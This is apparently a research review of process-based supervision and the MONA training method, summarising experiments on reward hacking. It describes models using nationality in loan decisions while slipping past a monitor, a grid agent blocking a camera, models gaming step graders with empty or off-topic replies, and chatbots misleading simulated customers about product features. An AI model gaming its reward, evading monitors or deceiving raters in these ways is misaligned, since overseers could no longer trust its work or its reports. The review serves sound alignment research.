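In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. It first summarized the application, then answered "accept" or "reject" after seeing only its own summary. An unchanging copy of the model rated from 0 to 10 how far each summary discussed or hinted at nationality, and each point on that scale reduced the reward by 0.1. The decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the recorded answer and −1 if it didn't.

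The researchers built the data so that using nationality would raise a model's reward. They labelled each application according to whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, reversed the label for a random 30% of applications, and then assigned nationalities according to the final labels. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A model that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.4 per decision (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1)), while one that used it could average 1.

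In five runs of each method, the models under ordinary training earned rewards above 0.4, which they could only have done by using nationality. The MONA models earned roughly 0.4. The monitor hardly penalized either group, with average penalties below 0.002. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The ordinary models' scores fell sharply, and the MONA models' scores didn't change. A bank that looked only at the monitor's reports and the reward would have chosen the models that discriminated.

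Under MONA, though, the only reward signal for the summary was the monitor's penalty, which a blank summary would also have avoided. A useful summary and a blank one could therefore earn the same reward, the same kind of tie that Filan raised about the easy tests. The model presumably wrote useful summaries because it already did so before training, and nothing in its reward reinforced the habit. This didn't cause trouble here, but a developer running much longer training would have reason to add some reward for usefulness.

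### Boxes, a camera and a best run out of three

The remaining experiment used the small grid with the boxes and the camera. The agent earned 1 for every box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. The intended behaviour was to push only one box. For the approval signal, the researchers calculated how well an agent behaving as intended would do from each position. The overseer therefore knew the right way to do the task, unlike in the other two experiments.

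Heath read the following rates from the data that the researchers released, without repeating the full training.

| Training | Gamed the camera | Behaved as intended | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These numbers are less decisive than they look. Heath describes the original results as averages of ten trials, but according to the appendix by Farquhar and colleagues, the plotted ordinary runs were the best of three, judged by reward. Since gaming earns the most reward, picking the best ordinary run means picking one that gamed. One of the three never learned the trick. If the released data come from those runs, the 91.5% figure measures how thoroughly an agent games once it has found the trick, not how often training leads an agent to find it.

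It is also less certain here that the rewards were identical. Heath describes the ordinary agent as optimizing the environment's reward over the whole task and mentions approval only for MONA. In a separate comparison, Farquhar and colleagues kept the approval signal the same and varied only the optimization horizon, using an exact calculation on the grid instead of a neural network. Gaming became more likely as the horizon grew, which is better evidence that short-sighted training was responsible for reducing it.

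The MONA paper also tests whether MONA prevents gaming or only keeps the agent from discovering it. MONA training started from an agent that always gamed the camera. The agent stopped doing this and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. So MONA can remove gaming that an agent has already learned, at least when the overseer's approval is this good.

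In another variation, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the trick needed, the longer the optimization horizon could be before the agent started gaming. Developers can't easily use this in practice, because they would have to know the length of tricks they haven't thought of.

The three experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works as the theorem about incentives predicts, but much weaker evidence about its value for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The language models took two steps per task, the grid is a toy environment, and MONA's inventors chose all three settings to bring out gaming. In a long task, ordinary training might rarely find tricks that need many steps, which would leave MONA less to prevent. It might also find tricks that nobody recognizes, which would make MONA worth more than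 these experiments suggest.

### Gaming that fits inside one step

MONA does not address single-step gaming, such as the programs that return the expected test outputs, and Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They make what they call a pragmatic argument, that people can usually detect and prevent single-step gaming more easily than multi-step gaming. The argument requires developers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Farquhar and colleagues think this may severely limit step size for strongly superhuman agents.

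The overseer will often be a model, because people can't read everything an agent does. Recent experiments with process reward models, which score a written solution passage by passage, show how such graders fail. The model being trained usually writes the whole solution before it gets any response, so a developer using MONA could treat the solution as one step. MONA would then depend on the overseer to prevent failures like those below.

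In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on a large collection of mathematical solutions in which people had marked each passage right or wrong. They then used its scores to train language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. At first they credited each passage with its own score plus all later scores, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The models soon learned to write plans without solving the problems.

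Suppose a model writes two planning passages, which the grader scores 0.9 each, and then a wrong calculation, which it scores −0.5. If each passage is credited with its own score plus all later scores, the three get 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5. Training then makes the calculation less common but the planning more common, even though the attempt failed. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the worst passage's score to that passage and every one before it. All three passages then get −0.5, so the whole attempt becomes less likely.

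With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the new rule, grading the passages worked at least as well as grading the results for a while. The best saved version of the model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a model trained only on whether its answers were right.

After about 270 updates, the share of right answers dropped sharply while the grader's scores continued to rise. The drop came from replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", and from empty replies. The grader scored each passage without knowing whether anything would follow it, and these replies contain no mathematical errors. Some form of gaming appeared in every run that used only the grader.

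MONA's rule wouldn't have prevented this. The reply "Thank you." gets its high score immediately, so removing the credit from later passages leaves the trick just as rewarding. Supplying the right answers for about a tenth of the problems made training stable, and the best model averaged 53.3. But using those answers brings results back into training, which supporters of process-based supervision want to avoid.

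Checking answers didn't make the training safe either. In a variation that used both signals but doubled the weight of the grader's scores, training collapsed within five updates, after the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still counted as correct. When the researchers tried treating highly repetitive solutions as wrong, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their measure of repetition missed, a small example of training against a weak detector and getting evasion.

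### Other ways to please a step grader

The way developers combine step scores can give models new ways to game the reward. In the experiments for *ScalePRM* (2025), one version of the reward gave 40% weight to the average step score and 60% to the grader's verdict on the whole solution. Models learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one has an average of 75%. If the model divides the three correct steps into nine, the average rises to 90% and the reward rises by 0.06, though the mathematics is no better. Another version had the opposite effect, and models collapsed to single-step solutions.

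In a third trick, the model attempted the assigned problem, then added a different problem that was already solved. The grader, which judged the whole text without any rule about its format, gave full marks. Training against the step-based graders reached a perfect reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates.

A model trained to critique work can game its reward much as the model doing the work can. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes training a model to write critiques that resemble people's critiques. When the reward depended only on how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques, so the researchers switched to a measure that also penalized points no human made. Late in training, the model started repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose unreasonably while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader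 to check for repeated arguments first.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) patches the grader of the process, much as the repairs in the previous section patched the grader of the result. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar patch for agents that run commands on a computer. A language model judges whether the agent works in a good way, such as by fixing its code and trying again. An agent can satisfy this judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything, so the researchers added simple programmed checks for repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks can only subtract points, so an agent can't earn reward by exploiting them. The researchers think the checks largely prevent the most common tricks, but less common ones remain possible.

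*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports early gaming when a model judge scored an AI tutor for medical students against a list of criteria. The final reward includes a veto, a large penalty for any response that fails a critical criterion, however well it does on the others. The veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and to under 2% later. Those responses mostly failed on medical safety or format, so the drop shows that the tutor learned the rules, but not how much gaming remained.

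These cases support the critics who say that gaming moves to the grader. They also partly support Farquhar and colleagues, because most of the tricks are crude and a person reading the output would spot them quickly. The graders were fixed models that scored huge numbers of attempts, whereas a MONA overseer could spend hours on one step. But researchers can only report the tricks they noticed, and tricks are easy to notice in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues could see the right answers disappearing because they kept checking the answers, even in runs that didn't train on them.

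### Persuading the overseer

A wrong proposal can be hard to catch if it sounds right. Wen and colleagues studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which Farquhar and colleagues cite among their examples of gaming by language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its replies. Raters usually judge a reply as soon as they have read it, so RLHF resembles approval more than grading by results. If RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters, a MONA agent could learn to mislead its overseer in the same way.

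*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with shopping assistants. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. A larger language model played the customer, made the purchase and rated the chatbot. When it rated the conversation immediately, training raised the ratings while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did.

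Liang and colleagues then tried what they call hindsight simulation, in which the simulated customer rates the chatbot only after seeing how the purchase turned out. A language model simulates the outcome, so a customer who bought the wrong television knows it before giving a rating. Chatbots trained this way became more truthful, and the value of the purchases rose along with the ratings.

They tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. The value of the outcome was −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product after learning the truth.

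| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The top row is the most awkward result for supporters of advance approval. People liked the misleading chatbot about as much as the honest one until they found out what had happened, so an overseer in their position would have approved both.

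The improvement also carried over somewhat to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings. However, the training ratings came from a language model, not from people. The 200 participants tested the finished chatbots, so we don't know how well real customers' ratings would have worked for training.

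### Does the overseer need hindsight?

The simplest answer to Liang and colleagues is that their customers lacked information someone could have given them in advance. An overseer with the product table would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought a television. MONA allows the overseer to use the table, because it isn't a consequence of the chatbot's action. On this reading, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on approval from people who can't check what the agent tells them, and weaker evidence against advance approval in general.

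A simulated outcome also can't contain anything the simulator couldn't already predict. If a simulator can predict that a medicine will cause headaches, an overseer could get that forecast before approving the prescription. Real hindsight can supply new information, such as when someone takes the medicine and gets a headache. Liang and colleagues used simulated hindsight because exposing people to real consequences would be impractical and often unethical.

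But hindsight simulation can prevent a kind of gaming that a better-informed overseer might not. Liang and colleagues argue that immediate ratings go wrong because the AI can influence what the rater expects to happen. Their simulator can work out the facts without reading the conversation, so the AI gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it will be. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because its mistakes don't depend on what the AI says. An overseer who reads the AI's explanation before making a forecast lacks this protection.

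Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues address a single-step problem, sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues worry about gaming over several steps, which feedback based on outcomes can bring back, as it did in their loan task when approval came from simulated continuations. For future superhuman systems, they think it safer to approve actions in advance and deal with single-step gaming through scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

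The two positions differ over how the AI's words can still affect its reward under hindsight simulation. The simulator ignores those words when it works out the facts, but the customer's decision still depends on them, and the reward depends on what follows from that decision. In a shop with one purchase, this is harmless, since the chatbot can only do well by steering people to a suitable product. But suppose the AI is a financial adviser, the simulation covers one year, and the adviser can steer clients into a fund that pays steadily for two years and then collapses. The simulated clients are delighted, so training rewards the advice. Someone who read the fund's terms beforehand might have refused to approve it. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

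In their reply, Farquhar and colleagues rely on scalable oversight to stop the kind of deception that Liang and colleagues measured, but none of Farquhar's three experiments tests whether it can. In the programming and loan tasks, the graders looked for specific faults in a short text, and the models had little opportunity to argue with them.

An experiment with the shopping assistant could narrow the disagreement. One group of overseers would see the product table and rate the chatbot before the purchase, and another would rate it after the simulated outcome. If the informed overseers did as well as the second group, developers could avoid most of the deception without using outcomes in the reward. If they did worse because a fluent chatbot persuaded them to disregard what the table showed, relying on advance approval would be much harder to defend. The same chatbots could then advise customers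 over a series of purchases, where an early recommendation can set up a later one, to test whether hindsight brings back the multi-step gaming that Farquhar and colleagues expect.

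## How much competence is lost when results are ignored

To measure how much competence is lost, a developer would train the same model twice, once on results and once on step scores that ignore results, and compare the two on a test that neither could game. Researchers have rarely done all of this. Some trained a grader but did not train the agent. Others let results influence the training that was supposed to ignore them, or tested small agents on very short tasks.

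MONA's programming experiment doesn't measure the loss of competence either. The MONA models did better on the reliable tests, but largely because ordinary training had taught the other models to game their reward. The loss only shows up in tasks where training on results works as intended, and Farquhar and colleagues didn't choose such tasks.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In the oldest of these comparisons, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a language model on school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which the written reasoning contains a mistake. People judged the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct final answers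 from each model.

To train on results, the researchers had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer, regardless of their reasoning. To train on the process, they had it imitate full solutions written by people. They also trained two graders. After each line, the answer-trained grader predicts whether the final answer will be right, and the step-trained grader predicts whether all the lines so far are right. A grader can pick the best of 96 solutions during a test or supply the reward in further training.

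| How the model learned | What chose among its 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitating people's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own solutions with right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| By imitating people's solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
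| By imitating people's solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from the answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from the step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on right answers and models trained on people's solutions got almost the same number of answers right, but those trained on right answers reasoned badly more often. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, one of them wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the correct answer of 12. The figures for bad reasoning are rough, though. The 19.8% is the midpoint between 7.9%, if both raters have to find a mistake, and 31.7%, if one is enough.

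Imitation also took more work from people. A right answer is between one and four tokens long, while a full solution takes hundreds.

The answer-trained grader's predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched whether the final answer was right only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics may be unusual, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. By contrast, an assistant that learns from users' satisfaction could raise its ratings by manipulating the users.

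The last row of the table comes closest to process-based supervision. In that version, each line was a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, the step-trained grader chose one, and the model learned from the choice without any credit for later lines. When the trained model gave a single answer without the grader, its error was 34.4%. Training on right answers after the same imitation stage gave 35.0%, and training against the answer-trained grader gave 31.2%. The measured loss therefore ranged from nothing to about three percentage points, depending on the comparison.

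But results still influenced this training in three ways. The step-trained grader started out as a copy of the answer-trained one, because only 1,560 solutions had step labels. The people who labelled the steps could see a reference solution, which an overseer approving an agent's email does not have. The researchers trained for five rounds and kept the model from the round with the lowest final-answer error.

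### A better way to choose among solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder competition problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or ambiguous. The researchers trained one grader on these labels and another on whether final answers were right. Each grader then picked one solution from many that a version of GPT-4 had written.

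With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the step-trained grader picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On questions from recent exams, which the model could not have seen before, and with 100 solutions for each, the step-trained grader scored 72.9%. The answer-trained grader scored 63.8%, only slightly above the 61.3% from taking the most common answer.

The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical. The grader trained on step labels still did better, however many solutions the two learned from. Lightman and colleagues think this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong conveys little, while a step label shows where the mistake is. They call this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed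 better.

That is a fair description of the graders, but no agent in the experiment learned from them. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. A fixed model can't learn which replies the grader scores highly, so the experiment avoids the problem that later ruined Cheng and colleagues' training runs, where the grader gave high scores to replies like "Thank you."

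The step labels depended on results too. The labellers could see the right final answer, and the researchers mostly showed them convincing solutions with wrong final answers. This was a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, but a developer can't do the same for a task with no answer key.

### Why DeepSeek trained on answers

By 2025, developers usually trained reasoning models by rewarding final answers that a program could check. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) call this a core driver of progress in such models. The Chinese company DeepSeek was unusually open in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) about why it chose this method.

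DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero for right answers and for using the required format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had earlier tried a process reward model and dropped it, for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews the company's record of failed attempts. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a model which scores the process "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that developers have to keep retraining it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company raises the same concern about reward hacking for any neural network that grades reasoning, including one that grades only results.

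DeepSeek had a further reason. It suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would stop the model from finding better ones, a concern close to Sutton's lesson about methods that depend on human knowledge. During training, R1-Zero began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work, went back and tried alternatives. A grader that marks down every wrong step would probably discourage some of this, because trying an idea and abandoning it can leave a wrong step in a solution that ends with the right answer.

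These are reasons for abandoning one kind of grader, and some of them don't apply to agents. An agent's step ends when the environment responds, so nobody has to decide where it ends. But judging whether a step is good is at least as hard for an agent's email as for a line of algebra.

Ignoring the process also left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the finished R1 model's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and found that this slightly lowered performance. R1 still learned mainly from right answers. For requests with no checkable answer, such as general questions, DeepSeek used learned graders, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use seemed to lead to the model gaming the graders.

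### Step scores when every answer is wrong

Step scores might help with problems a model rarely solves, where training on answers often teaches it nothing. DeepSeek's method has the model write a group of solutions to the same problem, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every solution is wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the reward. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all the solutions in a group of eight will be wrong about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

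Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of the problems in a standard training set and on 82.9% in a harder one. After one pass through the training data, these figures had fallen only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

The VeriGate method trains on right answers whenever a group contains both right and wrong ones. When all the answers are wrong, it switches to scores from a process reward model. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of later steps, then compares the total with the group average.

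Agrawal and colleagues report that accuracy improved by about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures average the relative gains on six sets of problems, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Average accuracy rose by 3 percentage points for the small model, from 24.8% to 27.8%, and by 1.6 points for the larger one, from 42.0% to 43.6%. The larger model's biggest relative gain, about 50%, came from solving three of the 30 AIME problems instead of two. Dr. GRPO, an improved method that used answers alone, beat VeriGate with the small model on two of the six sets, though its average was about a point lower. On one set it scored 44.4% to VeriGate's 41.6%, and on the other, the AIME problems, it scored 3.3% while VeriGate solved none.

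Step scores probably help a little as a supplement. This doesn't show how much competence is lost by ignoring results, because VeriGate ignores them only when they carry no information.

### Taking the answers away

Agrawal and colleagues also ran versions that trained on step scores alone. One multiplied a solution's step scores into a single score. The other credited steps as VeriGate does, but for every problem. The table gives average accuracy over the six problem sets.

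| What the model trained on | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Right answers, with step scores when all were wrong | 27.8% | 43.6% |
| Step scores only, multiplied together | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Step scores only, credited as in VeriGate | 21.7% | not reported |

The small model lost either three or fifteen points when the researchers ignored the answers, depending on how they used the scores. The larger model lost only about one point, and it's not clear why its loss was so much smaller.

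The fifteen-point loss seems to come from the model gaming its grader. During training on problems the model had been failing, the multiplied step scores rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. The training grader gave the resulting solutions an average of 0.51, but an independent grader gave them 0.03. VeriGate's solutions got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. A loss of competence measured this way therefore includes damage from gaming the grader, as well as any loss that would remain with a grader the model couldn't fool.

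Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They built a step grader without using correct answers or human labels. They used a 14-billion-parameter language model to estimate how plausible each possible location was for the first mistake in a solution, judging several solutions together. They then trained the grader to agree with these judgements and used it to train three smaller models. The table shows each model's average accuracy on three sets of problems.

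| Model | Right answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6%* | 48.2%* |

The models trained without answers did slightly better than those trained on answers. This may be partly because models can still learn from step scores when every attempt fails. Cheng and colleagues had also seen a gain of about a point from step scores before gaming began.

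The asterisks are there because the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model started gaming the grader before training finished, so Gadetsky and colleagues measured its accuracy at the last version saved before that happened. Finding that version requires noticing when the gaming began. This is easy in mathematics, where anyone can check the answers, but a developer without results to look at might keep training and end up with a much worse model.

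Gadetsky and colleagues trained a grader on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, and it did worse. The larger mathematics model gamed it within 50 rounds of training, while the smaller one took several hundred. The two experiments suggest that a grader's accuracy on solutions from a fixed model is a poor guide to how well it resists being gamed by a model training against it.

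Since MONA would treat a written solution as a single step, Gadetsky and colleagues measured what happens when a judge replaces the answer key on a one-step task. They found no loss of competence as long as the judge remained reliable. This supports process-based supervision, but the judge was larger than any model it judged. Supporters eventually want to supervise agents more capable than their overseers, and the result could be different in that case.

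### Looking a few steps ahead

Developers who find that MONA loses too much competence can use an adjustable version called M-step MONA. It credits each action with the rewards from M steps and uses the overseer's approval for what happens after that. With M = 3, an action at step 10 gets credit for the rewards at steps 10, 11 and 12, and the overseer forecasts the value of the rest. M = 1 is ordinary MONA. If M covers the whole task, the overseer has nothing left to forecast, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

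The value of a larger M depends on how accurate the forecasts are. In the camera experiment, where an agent pushes boxes around a grid, each move lowers the reward by 0.01, so a wasted move that has to be undone lowers it by 0.02. An overseer whose forecasts are typically off by 0.05 would often rate a wasted move above a useful one. If the errors vary randomly, they average out over many attempts and the agent just learns more slowly. If the overseer makes the same error whenever the agent reaches a certain position, the agent permanently learns the wrong move there. Two such errors in neighbouring positions could send it back and forth until it runs out of moves. Ordinary training corrects such mistakes because attempts that wander end with a lower total reward.

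Farquhar and colleagues considered noisy forecasts of this kind as well as exact ones. A longer horizon M is a natural remedy for the noise, since it replaces part of the forecast with actual rewards. In an invented example, the agent needs eight moves to push the nearest box into the hole, and twenty to block the camera and push in two boxes. With M = 10, the agent learns to reach the hole from the actual reward, however poor the overseer's forecasts are. But at the start of the trick it gets no credit for the second box, because that reward comes too late to count. With M = 20, the forecasts hardly matter, but the agent gets credit for the whole trick.

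This matches the camera experiment, in which longer horizons made gaming more likely. A developer can therefore recover some competence safely if useful actions are rewarded sooner than tricks. This is true in the grid, but an agent that designs aeroplanes may wait weeks for a useful action to be rewarded, while a trick might be rewarded the next day.

### An overseer that has to learn

In the camera experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval exactly, which nobody can do for a realistic task. Heath replaced this calculation with a learned overseer. He sampled moves from many attempts and trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the chance that an attempt would end with the intended behaviour and the other the chance that it would end in gaming. The approval for a move was the first estimate minus the second. Because the classifiers learned from how earlier attempts turned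 out, the approval includes some information about results.

Heath varied the amount of data for the overseer, the method of adjusting its estimates, and the horizon, which was one or four steps. He reports that heavy gaming did not return in any of these runs. In the best run, the agent never gamed the camera and behaved as intended 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

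The gap of 88 percentage points is probably due mostly to undertrained agents, not to the use of a realistic overseer. Heath trained his agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, while the original runs used about a million. If a step here means one move on the grid, as it usually does in this kind of software, the best run of 1,536 steps amounts to only about thirty attempts of the maximum length. Heath also ran most settings only once, so luck could account for many of the differences between them.

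The zero for gaming is weak evidence for the same reason. The camera trick takes three well-placed boxes, and an agent that rarely pushes in even one can't do it. Heath makes this point, and also suggests that the learned overseer may have been too poor to teach anything, in which case a million steps wouldn't help. His best result came from a run of 1,536 steps, though he also tried 3,072. That slightly supports this explanation, but with single runs the difference could easily be chance.

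Training an agent with perfect approval for 1,536 steps would separate these explanations. If it also fails, the short training is the cause, and if it succeeds, the learned overseer is. Longer runs with the learned overseer would then show whether competence returns and whether gaming returns with it. Heath lists longer runs as future work.

### Long agent tasks

All of these measurements come from written solutions to mathematics problems or from a small grid. None measures how much competence an agent loses when developers train it on approval for a task with hundreds of steps, such as running a software project. Agrawal and colleagues say they haven't tested tool use or long-horizon planning.

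The mathematics results are a poor guide to such tasks. Everything a grader needs to judge a line of algebra is on the page, while Byrnes's auditor has to catch up on weeks of an aeroplane's design. A line of algebra is also right or wrong whatever comes after it, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of an agent's single action isn't clear-cut, so researchers have to estimate it from how the task turns out. Some tasks also require knowledge that few people have. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing computer chips, where a program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging each decision along the way takes detailed expertise.

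Small losses could also add up over a long task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent trained on results makes the right move 99.5% of the time and one trained on approval does so 99% of the time. If any mistake is fatal, they succeed on a four-step task 98% and 96% of the time, a difference that would be hard to detect in most of the experiments above. On a 300-step task, they succeed 22% and 5% of the time. Real agents can often undo their mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller.

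But longer tasks also make training on results harder. A single reward at the end of 300 steps gives very little information about any one of them, and an agent that almost never finishes the task almost never gets a reward. Training on approval could therefore sacrifice less competence as tasks get longer, or even produce more than training on results does, as it did for Gadetsky and colleagues in mathematics. This is most likely where attempts are expensive, as with Byrnes's aeroplane.

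Repairing software would be a good task for measuring how much competence is lost, because thorough hidden tests can show whether a repair works. One agent would train on the hidden tests and another on the approval of an overseer who never sees them, with the same computing power for both. The researchers would have to report how much time the overseer spent, since the loss could be small only because the overseer spent a lot of time. Uesato and colleagues used final answers to decide when to stop training and which saved version to keep. The researchers would have to avoid using the hidden tests this way for the approval-trained agent, because it would then benefit from results it was supposed to do without.

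## When every step is approved and the whole is wrong

In longer work, every step can deserve its approval and the finished product can still be wrong. This way of losing competence would hardly show up in the mathematics experiments, because a written solution with no wrong line is almost always right. Suppose, for example, that an agent does Ought's literature review on iron supplements in twenty subtasks, from clarifying the question to writing the summary, and an overseer judges each subtask without looking at the others.

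### A review in which every part passes

Two subtasks can rest on conflicting assumptions. A common iron tablet contains 325 milligrams of ferrous sulfate, which supplies about 65 milligrams of iron. If the agent records doses by the weight of the compound in one subtask and by the weight of the iron in another, both resulting tables are correct, but a summary that combines them will make the same dose look five times larger in one table than in the other.

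The review may need a subtask that nobody set. For example, researchers sometimes publish several papers on the same trial. If no subtask checks for this, the review counts the same patients two or three times and its findings look more certain than they should. Ought points out that splitting up a task is itself a subtask, so an overseer can judge the list of subtasks as well as the work on each one. But it is harder to notice a missing subtask than to judge the ones listed.

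Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a paper reports that iron slightly reduced tiredness in women with low iron stores. The agent leaves out the low iron stores in its extract, changes "slightly reduced" to "reduced" in the comparison table, and leaves out that the subjects were women in the summary. Each version is an acceptable shortening of the one before, but the summary implies that iron reduces tiredness in anyone.

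Finally, a sound plan can pursue the wrong goal. The person asking is tired and wants to know if iron will help. Many trials measure haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, because it is easy to measure. If the first subtask defines the benefit as higher haemoglobin, the agent can complete the other nineteen without error and still not find out whether iron relieves tiredness.

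### Thirty-nine things that have to hold

Suppose each of the twenty subtasks comes out right 98% of the time. There are 19 joins between them, where one subtask's result becomes the next one's starting material. Suppose each join holds 97% of the time and no subtask grader checks the joins. If failures are independent and any failure spoils the review, the chance of a sound review is the product of all 39 probabilities.

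| | Calculation | Chance that the whole review is right |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks can fail, joins always hold | 0.98²⁰ | 67% |
| Subtasks are perfect, joins can fail | 0.97¹⁹ | 56% |
| Both can fail | 0.98²⁰ × 0.97¹⁹ | 37% |

The middle row shows a limit of step supervision, because even perfect grading of the subtasks can't raise the whole review's success rate above 56%. For the review to succeed 90% of the time, each of the 39 parts and joins would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

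Real failures are rarely independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that apply however the failures are related. The whole can't be more reliable than its weakest part, and its failure rate can't exceed the sum of its parts' failure rates. Within those limits, the reliability of this review could be anywhere from 3% to 97%. If badly written papers cause most of the failures, and each makes several subtasks fail, the failures cluster in a few reviews and the rest come out well.

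The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs an error later, but agents often do. *ProST* (2025), which trained teams of small language models on gradually more subtasks, found that teams given standard training made many errors in tasks they went on to complete.

*Odds Law* concludes that splitting work into dependent steps can only reduce reliability. This is true if each step stays as reliable as it was before the split. Supporters of decomposition expect smaller steps to be more reliable. Splitting then helps only if that gain exceeds the reliability lost where the steps join.

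### Subtask scores beside whole-task scores

On *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test in which agents do healthcare administration on a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of whole tasks. Subtask scores therefore overstate how reliably an agent completes whole tasks. The gap doesn't show that the agent had trouble fitting subtasks together, because independent errors at the same rate would produce it in any task with six subtasks (0.897⁶ ≈ 0.52).

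*HeLM* (2026) is more informative about the cause. It scored robots by the share of subtasks they completed, and separately noted whether they did the subtasks in the right order and stopped when they had finished. Under a strict score for the whole task, the baseline methods fell to near zero on most tasks. Order and stopping point are properties of the whole task, so a grader who looks at one subtask can't assess them.

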